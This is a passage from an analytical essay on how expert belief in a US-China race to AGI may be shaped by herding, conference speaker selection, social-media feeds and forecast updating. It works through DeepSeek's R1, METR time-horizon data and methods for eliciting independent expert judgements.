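If AI forums work the same way, early upvotes from friends can inflate a post's score, while early downvotes from opponents have little effect. But Muchnik and colleagues found that herding varied by topic and by whether the opinions people saw came from friends or enemies, so the 25 percent figure may not apply elsewhere. They also measured how people rated comments, not what they believed. Someone can upvote a well-written post about a Chinese AGI programme without believing that the programme exists.

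Some forums may add to the problem by giving popular users heavier votes. *Degree-Weighted Social Learning* (2023) models people who give more weight to colleagues with more connections. A group that does this can agree sooner but find it harder to learn the truth. The extra weight could still help if the popular users know more.

### Conferences

An organiser decides who speaks, in what order and on what question. One panel without a dissenter means little, because it could easily happen by chance. If 30 percent of experts doubt a claim and an organiser picks four at random, there is a 24 percent chance that none of them doubts it. The chance of this happening on ten such panels in a row is less than one in a million, so an unbroken run of agreement reflects how organisers chose the speakers more than what experts believe.

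The order in which people speak also affects a group's views. According to *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017), when people herd naively, the first to act have undue influence on what the group eventually believes.

The Hill and Valley Forum, an annual meeting of technology executives and American politicians, shows how selection works. Jacob Helberg, the commissioner who told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, founded it with the investors Delian Asparouhov and Christian Garrett. The Daily Herald's *The tech billionaires who helped ban TikTok want to write AI rules* reports that it began in 2022 as a Washington dinner for about 100 investors and lawmakers. Axios' *Why Hill and Valley is defense tech's "Rosetta Stone"* (2025) reports that by July 2025 it was co-hosting a summit with President Trump called "Winning the AI Race".

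The forum describes itself as neutral on its web page *Why We're Here*, but also states there as a premise that technological leadership will determine the century's defining geopolitical competition. According to New York University's summary of *A.I. Leaders Press Advantage With Congress as China Tensions Rise* (2024), the forum's first public event, in May 2024, aimed at "drumming up more hawkishness" about China's progress in AI. Speakers discussed "America's Readiness for an AI Pearl Harbor", a title that leaves room for disagreement about how to compete but little about whether a race exists.

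The organisers have also been open about whom they want to attend. The Washington Times (2025) reported in April that Asparouhov had criticised Bill Gurley, whose investment firm had reportedly just backed a Chinese AI start-up. Asparouhov said Gurley wouldn't be attending but would be welcome if he reversed his stance. The report doesn't establish whether Gurley had wanted to come.

At the 2026 forum, the panel on competing with China's defence industry consisted of Senator Jim Banks and Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, with a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital as moderator, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026). The panel had no academic or regional specialist to challenge them, though all three may know a good deal about China.

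Munis (2026), in *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy*, reports that China came up in nearly every session but that lawmakers and executives disagreed about whether American companies should sell their best technology abroad. House Speaker Mike Johnson asked companies to accept "minor constraints" and keep chips away from adversaries, and Banks promoted a bill to restrict chip exports. Critics alluded to Nvidia, which had recently won approval to sell advanced chips to China, without naming it. But its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had spoken at the forum the year before.

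Sankar even contradicted part of the race claim. He said that the Chinese treat AI as a tool for economic advantage, while American laboratories are "obsessed with this pursuit of AGI". Chan told Congress something similar. Sankar's company sells practical uses of AI, so he had a reason to favour that approach. Still, a reader who counted everyone at the forum as believing in a race to AGI would have been wrong about him.

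Helberg said in 2024 that views once controversial in Silicon Valley had become the consensus. Some people may have changed their minds. Helberg worked to persuade them during his campaign against TikTok, accepting every speaking invitation for more than a year and flying to Washington three times a week with the same message. But a consensus can also form because new people arrive, even if nobody already there changes their mind. Asparouhov told Axios that many more companies were starting up and many more people wanted to serve the national security community.

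### Social media

A feed can mislead people without showing them anything false. Suppose 100 analysts honestly estimate how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, and their estimates average seven months with a standard deviation of two months. If people mostly share the five most alarming estimates, readers will see five analysts who put the gap at about three months, and may take them for five independent confirmations. If people mostly shared the five most reassuring estimates, readers would see a gap of about 11 months.

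Striking claims probably spread further. The headline "China just erased America's AI lead" is more tempting to share than a report that a Chinese model completed 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack.

The best recent evidence on whether feeds change opinions comes from Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned American X users to one of two feeds for about seven weeks. One showed posts from the accounts a person followed, newest first. The other used X's algorithm, which reorders posts and adds some from other accounts. In all, 4,965 people completed the study.

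Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. A shift of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th. The share with a negative view of Ukraine's president, for example, rose from 33 to 41 percent. Party loyalty and hostility between parties didn't change detectably.

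Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is partly because the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and people kept following them. This may also explain why a large study of Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no political effect from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Users had already spent years with algorithmic feeds when that study began.

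An AI strategy expert who switches to a chronological feed may therefore keep seeing accounts the algorithm recommended. Changing which accounts they follow would probably have more effect. But Gauthier and colleagues studied ordinary users, not specialists, and didn't ask about Chinese AI. Their experiment supports the claim that a feed can change opinions on current issues, but it can't show how far, or in which direction, feeds have moved experts' views on the race claim.

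### When similar views don't mean influence

The closest study of China experts' online writing is *Echo Chambers among Experts of Chinese Politics*, by Baranov, Costello and colleagues from University College Dublin. They analysed 26,688 blog posts by 134 self-described experts in Europe, Asia and North America. They used software to measure how positively or negatively each expert wrote about the Belt and Road Initiative, territorial conflicts in the South China Sea, and China's relationship to the war in Ukraine, then tested whether experts' tone followed that of other experts.

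They found strong evidence that it did. On all three topics, experts everywhere seemed to follow Europeans most and Asia-based authors second. American authors had little apparent effect.

Baranov and colleagues say this isn't solid proof of an echo chamber, which by their definition requires both a closed group of like-minded people and repetition within it. Echo chambers require tone to spread, so finding no spread would have been good evidence against them, but finding some leaves the question open. Tone is also a crude measure. One post might warn that Chinese loans give Beijing too much power, and another that the loans are failing. Both are negative, but they support opposite conclusions about Chinese strength.

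Events could also produce the pattern. If a Chinese ship rams a Philippine one, most experts will write more negatively about China that week. If the Europeans publish first, the others will appear to follow them even if they haven't read the Europeans' work.

In *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, Shalizi and Thomas (2010) use the old parental question about whether you would jump off a bridge if your friend did to illustrate how hard it is to tell why friends act alike. Ian might jump after Joey because Joey inspired him, because they became friends through a shared love of thrills, or because both are standing on a bridge that is falling down. Researchers call the second explanation homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties.

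Homophily can produce agreement among connected analysts even when none influences another. Suppose half of all analysts trained in security and half in Chinese politics. After reading the evidence alone, 80 percent of the security analysts and 30 percent of the China specialists accept the race claim. Each analyst follows only people with the same training. Among analysts who follow someone who accepts the claim, 66 percent accept it too, compared with 41 percent among those who follow someone who doubts it. It looks as if belief is spreading, but the difference disappears when a researcher compares analysts with the same training.

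That comparison works only if the researcher knows which trait mattered. Shalizi and Thomas prove that when an unmeasured trait affects both whom people follow and what they come to believe, observation can't separate influence from similarity without strong assumptions. Knowing who spoke first isn't enough, because two similar people may independently reach the same view a month apart.

Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009) studied how an online service spread through a messaging network. They found that earlier methods overstated friends' influence by 300 to 700 percent, and that similarity between friends explained more than half of the apparent contagion. They adjusted for 46 characteristics, but as Shalizi and Thomas point out, any they missed could still inflate the estimate of influence.

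Randomly changing what people see, as in the voting and X experiments, avoids the problem. Where that is impossible, Shalizi and Thomas describe a comparison devised by Felix Elwert and Nicholas Christakis. A researcher could check whether an analyst's views are closer to those of a writer the analyst reads than to those of a writer who is just as similar to the analyst but whom the analyst doesn't read. Any extra resemblance to the first writer is better evidence of influence than resemblance alone, provided both writers really are equally similar to the analyst.

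### A short audit of one forum or event

A reader can audit a single channel, such as a forum or conference, in an afternoon by asking four questions. The right-hand column applies them to what the Hill and Valley Forum has made public.

| Question | What to record | Hill and Valley Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the audience read or hear? | Names, employers and number of appearances | The website features 24 past speakers and attendees: 12 politicians or officials and 12 executives or investors |
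| Who is absent? | Kinds of people who know the subject but don't appear | None of the 24 is a full-time academic or think-tank researcher |
| What do speakers repeat? | Each claim, which part of the race claim it supports, and its original source | China as a threat, in nearly every 2026 session; much less clearly, China as a seeker of AGI |
| What comes first? | Keynotes, top posts and featured videos | A talk by Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan, with a summary that stresses American failings as well as China's rise |

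The 24 names come from the forum's page *Hill and Valley Forum 2025*, and Dimon's talk appears first among the highlights on its home page, *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley*. The forum chose which names to feature, so a proper audit would use the full programmes. Even that audit would miss the private dinners and small-group discussions, where people may speak more freely.

A reader can test whether votes on a discussion forum favour one side by comparing the 50 highest-scoring posts about China and AI from the past year with 50 chosen at random from the rest. Someone else records which posts assert the race claim, without seeing the scores. If 40 of the top posts and 25 of the others assert it, the difference is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18 points. Voters may have favoured the claim, or the posts asserting it may have been better. Comparing the evidence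 in a few posts from each group would help show which explanation is more likely.

The second question usually takes the most work, because the reader has to look outside the channel. Any new evidence found there belongs in the ledger. The absence of China specialists from a conference isn't evidence that its speakers are wrong about China. The same audit applies to events where nearly every speaker denies that there is a race.

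## Compare how far opinion moved with how far the evidence moved

A speech or a popular post can change what experts believe without telling them anything new. A reader who has a record of the experts' beliefs over time can check whether those beliefs moved around more than a reasonable person's would. The reader can also take each large shift, find the evidence that arrived just before it, and estimate how large a shift that evidence justified.

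### A test that needs only the forecasts

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, devised a test that works even when nobody knows what evidence a forecaster saw. It compares two quantities:

- **Movement** is the sum of the squared changes in a person's probability.
- **Uncertainty** is p(1 − p), where p is the probability. It peaks at 0.25 when p is one-half and falls to zero when the person is certain.

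For a rational forecaster, the expected movement in beliefs over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. People should change their minds because they are learning, and learning should, on average, make them more certain.

Suppose someone is about to watch two fair coin tosses and gives a 25 percent chance that both will land heads. Their uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the probability drops to zero, a movement of 0.25², or 0.0625. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50 percent, and the second toss takes it to zero or 100 percent, for a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5², or 0.3125. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the starting uncertainty.

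The proof is short. For a single change from p to q, some algebra gives:

**movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1)(p − q)**

A rational person's best guess of their next probability is their present one, because if they expected to be more confident tomorrow, they should already be more confident today. So q equals p on average, and the right-hand side averages zero. The formula gives a positive number when a belief moves toward one-half and a negative one when it moves away. A forecaster who keeps drifting back toward one-half is probably overreacting to new reports or forgetting old ones.

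Now suppose an analyst gives six monthly probabilities that China's leaders have made it a funded priority to reach AGI before the United States:

| Month | Probability | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | | 0.1600 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.0225 | 0.2275 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.0025 | 0.2100 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.0400 | 0.2500 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.0025 | 0.2475 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.0225 | 0.2400 |

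The analyst changed their mind five times, for a total movement of 0.09. Their uncertainty should have fallen by about as much, but it rose by 0.08, so the excess movement is 0.17.

### Why one series proves nothing

A reasonable analyst can produce that series if the evidence conflicts. Very large totals must be rare because movement can't be negative and its average is fixed, but this total isn't large. If the analyst learned that the claim was true, total movement would reach 0.25. The average is 0.16 for someone who starts at 20 percent and eventually learns whether the claim is true. That average allows a rational person to reach 0.25 up to 64 percent of the time.

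In a working paper with the same title, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) show how much one person's forecasts must move before the movement is strong evidence that the person isn't rational. They measure movement as the sum of squared changes in the forecast. A rational forecaster who starts at even odds will exceed a total of about 2.07 less than 5 percent of the time. A swing from 50 to 70 percent and back adds 0.08, so it would take 26 such swings to exceed that total.

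Too little movement is even harder to prove. Suppose a politician will win an election unless they make a gaffe. Each day without one makes victory slightly more likely, so an observer can rationally go from even odds to near certainty in tiny steps. An analyst whose belief in a Chinese AGI programme rose from 50 to 95 percent, five points at a time, would show a movement of 0.02 and a fall in uncertainty of 0.20. Either copied or independent reports could cause this pattern.

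The test needs many series to be useful. Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3, which would take 34 series like the analyst's. The series should also cover different questions, since 34 analysts who answer the same question will all react to the same news. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to a forecasting project in which 3,408 people made nearly 600,000 forecasts about 291 world events between 2011 and 2014. Movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20 percent. The same people tended to move too much in both halves of a year, so an organiser could identify forecasters who habitually overreact.

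Passing the test doesn't make a forecaster right. Someone who ignores half the evidence can pass, and so can someone who reasons consistently from a false picture of Chinese politics.

An organiser also can't run the test on a group's median, because the median doesn't track any one person's belief. Suppose five experts give probabilities of 10, 20, 30, 70 and 80 percent, with a median of 30. If the two lowest skip the next survey, the median rises to 70 although nobody has changed their mind. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026), a LessWrong post, follows named individuals for this reason.

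Median dates are even worse for this comparison. Augenblick and Rabin prove that if an observer doesn't know how uncertain a person was, any series of expected values could have come from a rational person. A forecast that swings between 2030 and 2045 might be reasonable for someone who thinks the true date could be 2200. Asking for the probability of AGI before a fixed year is better.

There appears to be no published record of individual AI strategy experts repeatedly giving probabilities for the race claim, so for now a reader has to study particular shifts in opinion and the evidence behind them.

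### What DeepSeek's R1 showed

DeepSeek released R1 for anyone to download on 20 January 2025 and described its method in a paper, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The researchers trained an existing model, V3-Base, on problems in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. They rewarded correct final answers without showing the model how a person would solve them. During training, an experimental version called R1-Zero improved from solving 15.6 percent of the problems in an American high-school mathematics competition to 77.9 percent. The score rose to 86.7 percent when the model tried each problem repeatedly and gave its most common answer. R1 itself had further training to make its reasoning readable and its answers more helpful.

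R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and the full version the month before R1, so by that comparison DeepSeek was about six weeks to four months behind. But OpenAI had already announced a stronger model, o3.

The widely reported cost of about $5.6 million came from DeepSeek's December 2024 report on V3. It covered only chip rental for V3's final training run, 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed $2 an hour, and left out earlier research, failed experiments and salaries. In September 2025, a version of the R1 paper in Nature put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at another $294,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on chips in total. The $5.6 million is not comparable to an American company's annual budget, which covers much more than one training run.

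Opinion moved abruptly about a week after R1's release. On 26 January the investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's "Sputnik moment". The next day Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent, erasing almost $600 billion of market value, and President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry. David Sacks took it as proof that the race was very competitive. But Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with the existing trend of falling prices.

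The Sputnik comparison treats R1 as evidence about the Chinese state. But the Soviet government built Sputnik, whereas DeepSeek belonged to the founder of a hedge fund, and the company gave its model away. R1's bearing on each part of the race claim was very different. The ratios here are rough guesses about what R1 justified in January 2025:

| Part of the race claim | What R1 added | Ratio | Evidence up to late 2026 |
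|---|---|---|---|
| Capability: a lag of six months or less | A model that anyone could test | 4 | Broad tests in 2026 found lags of roughly four to eight months |
| Company aims | A leading developer put scarce chips into research on reasoning | 1.5 | Some companies talk of AGI, but most of the industry stresses cheap, practical models |
| State aims | Almost nothing | 1 | Official plans still stress uses of AI, and the state has not centralised computing power |
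| Resources: matching the largest American training runs | Good results from limited chips, but no new supply of them | 1 | Chips are still scarce, and American companies spend far more |
| Lasting dominance | A follower caught up within months | 0.8 | No direct evidence about superintelligence |

The ratio of 4 comes from assuming that a model as good as R1 was 60 percent likely to appear if the lag was six months or less and 15 percent likely if it was longer. A reader who had put the chance of such a short lag at 30 percent should have raised it to 63 percent. A reader who had put the chance of a state AGI programme at 25 percent should have left it there. An analyst who went from 25 to 50 percent was treating R1 as three times as likely to appear with such a programme as without one, which is hard to defend because a private company published the method.

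Later evidence confirmed that Chinese companies could stay close behind, but not that they were about to take the lead. DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April 2026. The fear that cheap training would ruin the market for chips also looks mistaken, given how much American companies planned to spend in 2026.

The timing suggests that people were partly reacting to one another. The $5.6 million figure had been public for a month before the markets fell, and R1 had been out for a week. But during that week many people tried the model, and DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart, so some investors may have just been slow to notice real evidence.

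### AI timelines, where early movers had good reasons

Many people in AI safety have also changed their forecasts quickly, and in their case the evidence largely supports the change. Much of that evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

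In August 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that time horizons had doubled every 210 days historically, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days so far in 2025. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so by late November 2026 it would have reached 7 or 8 hours at the historical pace and about 23 hours at the 2025 pace. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The change of tasks makes the comparison inexact, but people who took the faster trend seriously in 2025 came much closer to this result than people who expected the old trend to return.

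Forecasters outside this community changed their views more slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey run from 20 April to 11 May. In one question, respondents predicted the longest task that any model would complete 80 percent of the time by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. That implies a doubling time of about seven months, while recent data suggested about four. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported that a model had reached 3.1 hours.

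| Forecast | Made | What came next |
|---|---|---|
| Ajeya Cotra: a 24-hour horizon by the end of 2026 | January 2026 | Up to 27 hours by November, on harder tasks |
| Cotra: over 100 hours by the end of 2026 | March 2026 | The same result |
| Median expert: a 3.4-hour horizon at 80 percent success by the end of 2026 | April–May 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches superintelligence in 2027 | April 2025 | Measured progress ran at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, later revised to 75 percent |
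| Median expert: a 60 percent chance that AI solves, or substantially helps solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | 2025 | Researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 |

The last forecast comes from *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same panel. The experts' 60 percent would be a 4 percent chance in any one year if spread evenly over 15 years. One surprise of that size doesn't discredit a panel, but this one points in the same direction as the time-horizon forecast.

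The early movers made mistakes too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, abandoned the January forecast after a new model reached about 12 hours, a result with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. By November the January forecast looked better than its replacement, although neither can be graded exactly because METR switched to harder tasks. The scores for *AI 2027* come from two of its own authors, Lifland and Kokotajlo, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

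Nobody can yet check the panel's forecast for AGI itself. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and expected this in 2050 if it happened, compared with 2047 for superforecasters. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel's forecasts for the next year's software tasks were too slow, which is a reason to suspect, though not proof, that its AGI forecast is too slow as well.

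Some evidence supports the panel. In METR's November tests, models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times longer than OpenAI's own figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

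ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty about human completion times changed the trend's doubling time by less than 10 percent, but that a systematic error in those times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, showed that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so two tenfold increases can represent different amounts of progress. Together, these results strongly support faster progress on software tasks that a computer can check, but give weaker support to any particular date for AGI.

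### How to price a jump in opinion

For each jump in opinion, a reader should name the evidence that arrived, say which part of the claim it concerns, and estimate the shift it justifies. The size of the actual jump can be put on the same scale:

**implied likelihood ratio = new odds ÷ old odds**

An expert who goes from 20 to 50 percent has moved from odds of 1:4 to 1:1, so the implied ratio is 4. If the evidence the reader can find is worth a ratio of only 1.5, it would have justified a move to 27 percent, and the rest of the jump needs another explanation. The expert may have copied somebody, heard a one-sided discussion or seen something the reader hasn't. The reader may also have misjudged the evidence, so a gap of less than a factor of two between the ratios means little.

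The AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, makes this fairly easy because it publishes its reasons. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) describe moving Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. By this they mean the point at which a leading AI company would sooner lay off its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. They give four reasons:

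- METR had improved its set of tasks.
- Results had arrived for three new models.
- They now thought horizons were doubling every four months or so, not every five and a half.
- Kokotajlo had lowered the horizon that an automated coder would need from three years to one, after being impressed by a new model.

The first three reasons all depend on METR's data, so they are not three independent sources. The fourth is a personal judgement, which others may reject while accepting the rest.

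*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group barely changed its forecasts in August. On 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the acceleration. Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that every forecaster in the group now expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Even under their most aggressive model, the chance of so much acceleration by November had been less than 4 percent.

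A result that surprising can justify a huge shift in opinion. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI is about to automate AI research. A report like METR's has a 12 percent chance of appearing if that is true and a 0.5 percent chance if it isn't. The forecaster should go from 30 to 91 percent. But the report is an estimate, and METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If mistakes would produce such a report 5 percent of the time when automation is still far off, the forecaster should only go to 51 percent. Much of the argument over the November jump is about how likely such a report would be if automation were still far off.

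*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects revised forecasts from other people, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and describes them as responses to the METR report. These revisions are therefore mostly interpretations of one source. The LessWrong post that tracked individual forecasters shows how people can copy one another even when they are moving in the right direction. Everyone in its small sample who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved toward an earlier date, and its author treated this as a reason to do the same. That is sensible if the others had evidence the author lacked, but if they were all relying on the same METR chart, it counts METR's results twice.

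A reader should look just as closely at people whose opinions didn't change. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. The analyst who doubled their estimate of a Chinese state programme because of R1 would be an example of overreaction, and a forecaster who ignored two years of faster AI progress would be an example of underreaction.

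### Errors that hindsight invites

A reader in late 2026 knows that DeepSeek didn't overtake the American companies, and can easily conclude that people should have known in January 2025 that it wouldn't. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas. He told some of them how it ended, but gave different groups different outcomes. People judged the outcome they were told more likely than others did.

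The best protection is to estimate the ratio from documents available at the time, ideally before learning how far opinion moved or what happened next. Whether a forecast came true doesn't settle whether it was well reasoned. If someone had predicted in January 2025 that China would take the lead within a year, the later eight-month gap would count against the prediction, but it wouldn't show that the evidence in January had pointed the other way.

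Studying only the jumps that people remember is also a mistake, because those tend to be the embarrassing ones. A reader could instead decide in advance to examine every shift of 15 points or more. AI news arrives daily, so some plausible cause will precede almost any shift. If similar news changed nobody's mind on other occasions, it probably didn't cause this shift.

### Evidence that only officials can see

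When officials become more alarmed without any public reason, they may have copied one another or read secret intelligence. A reader can't tell which from the alarm alone. How strongly the alarm suggests secret intelligence depends on how often officials would sound this way if they had seen nothing decisive.

Suppose a reader puts the chance of a secret Chinese AGI programme at 25 percent and thinks that, if it exists, there is a 40 percent chance that officials have proof and will hint at it. Officials without proof may drop the same hints because they have misread weak evidence or want a larger budget.

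| How often officials without proof would hint | Likelihood ratio of a hint | The reader's 25 percent becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.6 | 61% |
| 30% | 1.9 | 39% |
| 60% | 1.3 | 30% |

Past cases give some idea of which row to use. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American officials cited intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories. Much of it came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented the story. Secret evidence can also be more reassuring than the public debate. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles. The following year, a secret American estimate, based partly on satellite photographs, put the number of Soviet launchers at only 10 to 25.

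METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), suggests a way to make secret evidence more useful to outsiders. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. But METR kept the right to disclose the removals and which findings depended on the missing material, so readers know where they still have to trust METR. It also warned that much of that material had several plausible interpretations.

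A congressional committee or an inspector general with access to intelligence on Chinese AI could publish a similar statement, explaining which part of the race claim the intelligence concerns, whether it comes from more than one source, and whether the analysts who read it disagreed. Even excellent intelligence about smuggled chips, for example, might reveal little about what China's leaders want. Officials could also record their probabilities on many questions under seal. Because the excess-movement test uses only the probabilities and the outcomes, an auditor could later check for overreaction without seeing the intelligence.

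## Gather expert judgements without losing their independence

Past statements rarely reveal what experts would have thought on their own, so someone who needs to know may have to ask them for new judgements. The order of the steps in a panel or survey matters a great deal, because an expert who has seen the group's average can no longer give an estimate made without it.

### Choose people by the evidence they hold

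It is better for organisers to list the kinds of evidence that bear on each part of the race claim, then look for people who work with each kind. Most start with well-known names instead. On Chinese AI, the experts could include specialists who read party and ministry documents in Chinese, analysts who follow chip shipments, engineers who test Chinese models, and people who have worked at Chinese AI companies. Two or three of each may be enough, since one expert whose errors are unrelated to the others' can add more information than 40 experts from the same circle.

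The organiser can ask candidates what they have examined first-hand and which three sources they rely on most. If five candidates name the same newsletter, the panel needs only one or two of them.

This method gives the organiser a lot of power over the result. Someone who already believes in the race could fill the panel with people who study the Chinese military in different ways and describe the panel as diverse. Drawing names at random from a professional directory prevents this and is the right way to find out what a profession believes, but the panel will then rely on whatever sources the profession shares. One compromise is to publish the list of evidence types and let someone who disagrees with the organiser choose half the panel.

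### Write questions that events can settle

For McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, 17 AI safety experts answered questions about human-level AI. They often objected to the definition and answered a question they preferred. Experts who hear the question "Is China racing?" will probably do the same. A good question has a deadline and names the source that will settle it. These four could go to a panel in early 2027:

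| Part of the race claim | Question | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | On 31 December 2027, will the best Chinese model score at least as high as the best American model released by 30 June 2027? | Epoch AI's capability index or, if that has ended, CAISI's latest comparison |
| State aims, in words | By 31 December 2028, will China's State Council or the party's Central Committee publish a plan with a date or budget for AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks? | The Chinese text, as read by three translators chosen in advance |
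| State aims, in actions | By 31 December 2028, will the Chinese government have taken control of at least 100,000 advanced AI chips from private companies for one training project? | An official announcement, or reports by two news organisations with separate sources |
| Resources | By 31 December 2028, will a Chinese developer have used at least half as much computation to train a model as the largest American training run? | Epoch AI's published estimates |

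Precise questions can miss what matters. If Beijing ran a secret AGI programme and published nothing, the second question would resolve as "no". The organiser should therefore also ask experts the broad question of whether China's leaders have made reaching AGI first a funded priority, and how each answer to the precise questions would change their view.

Suppose an expert puts the broad claim at 20 percent, and would raise this to 60 percent if such a plan appeared and lower it to 15 percent if none did. These three numbers are consistent only if the expert gives the plan about an 11 percent chance of appearing, because 0.11 × 60 + 0.89 × 15 is about 20. If the expert puts that chance at 40 percent instead, the organiser can point out the conflict and ask which number they want to change.

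Nothing in the next two years is likely to settle whether superintelligence would bring lasting dominance. A panel can still collect arguments and probabilities on it, but nobody will be able to score them.

### Collect private estimates and reasons first

Each expert then answers alone and in writing, giving a probability, the main reasons on both sides, and the evidence that would most change their mind. The before-and-after test and the comparison of signed and anonymous answers both start from private answers like these, so an organiser can add either with little extra work.

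It helps to ask each expert for two probabilities, an independent impression and an all-things-considered view that also gives weight to what other people think. Suppose five experts have independent impressions of 20, 25, 30, 35 and 80 percent. The fifth is famous, and each of the others moves halfway toward that person's view. Their all-things-considered views are then 50, 52.5, 55, 57.5 and 80 percent, and the average has risen from 38 to 59 percent without any new evidence. The four may be right to defer if the famous expert knows more. With both sets of numbers, the organiser can see how much they deferred and decide how much of that to accept.

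People can't separate the two perfectly because they forget where their opinions came from. Asking for the second number also makes the questionnaire longer. McLean asked the 17 experts to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others, and they were more divided on important questions than an outsider might expect. But McLean had no comparison group that was free to defer, so the interviews don't show that the instruction caused the disagreement.

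### Why experiments on sharing estimates disagree

Researchers disagree most about whether people should see one another's answers. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and paid them for accurate answers to six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland recorded in 2006. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for two questions, everyone's estimates for another two, and nothing for the other two.

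When students saw others' estimates, their answers became much less varied, but the group's combined estimate didn't significantly improve. The students became more confident anyway. The truth also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range, so the range became a worse guide for an outsider.

A simple identity helps to interpret this result:

**error of the average = average individual error − variety**

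Both errors are squared, and variety is the variance of the estimates. Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind and four analysts say 3, 5, 9 and 13 months. Their average is 7.5, the average individual error is 15 and the variety is 14.75, so the group's error is 0.25. If everyone moves halfway toward the average, the individual error falls to 3.94 and the variety to 3.69, so the group's error is still 0.25. The analysts are closer to the truth on average, but the group's estimate is no better.

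In 2017 Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reported a larger experiment with more encouraging results. They recruited 1,360 people online and placed most of them in networks of 40 to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar. In some networks everyone had the same number of contacts, and the error of the group's average fell by 10 percent over two rounds of revision, partly because people with accurate first estimates changed them less. In other networks one person had far more contacts than anyone else. The error fell by 43 percent when that person's first estimate pulled the group toward the truth, and rose by 19 percent when it pulled the group away from it.

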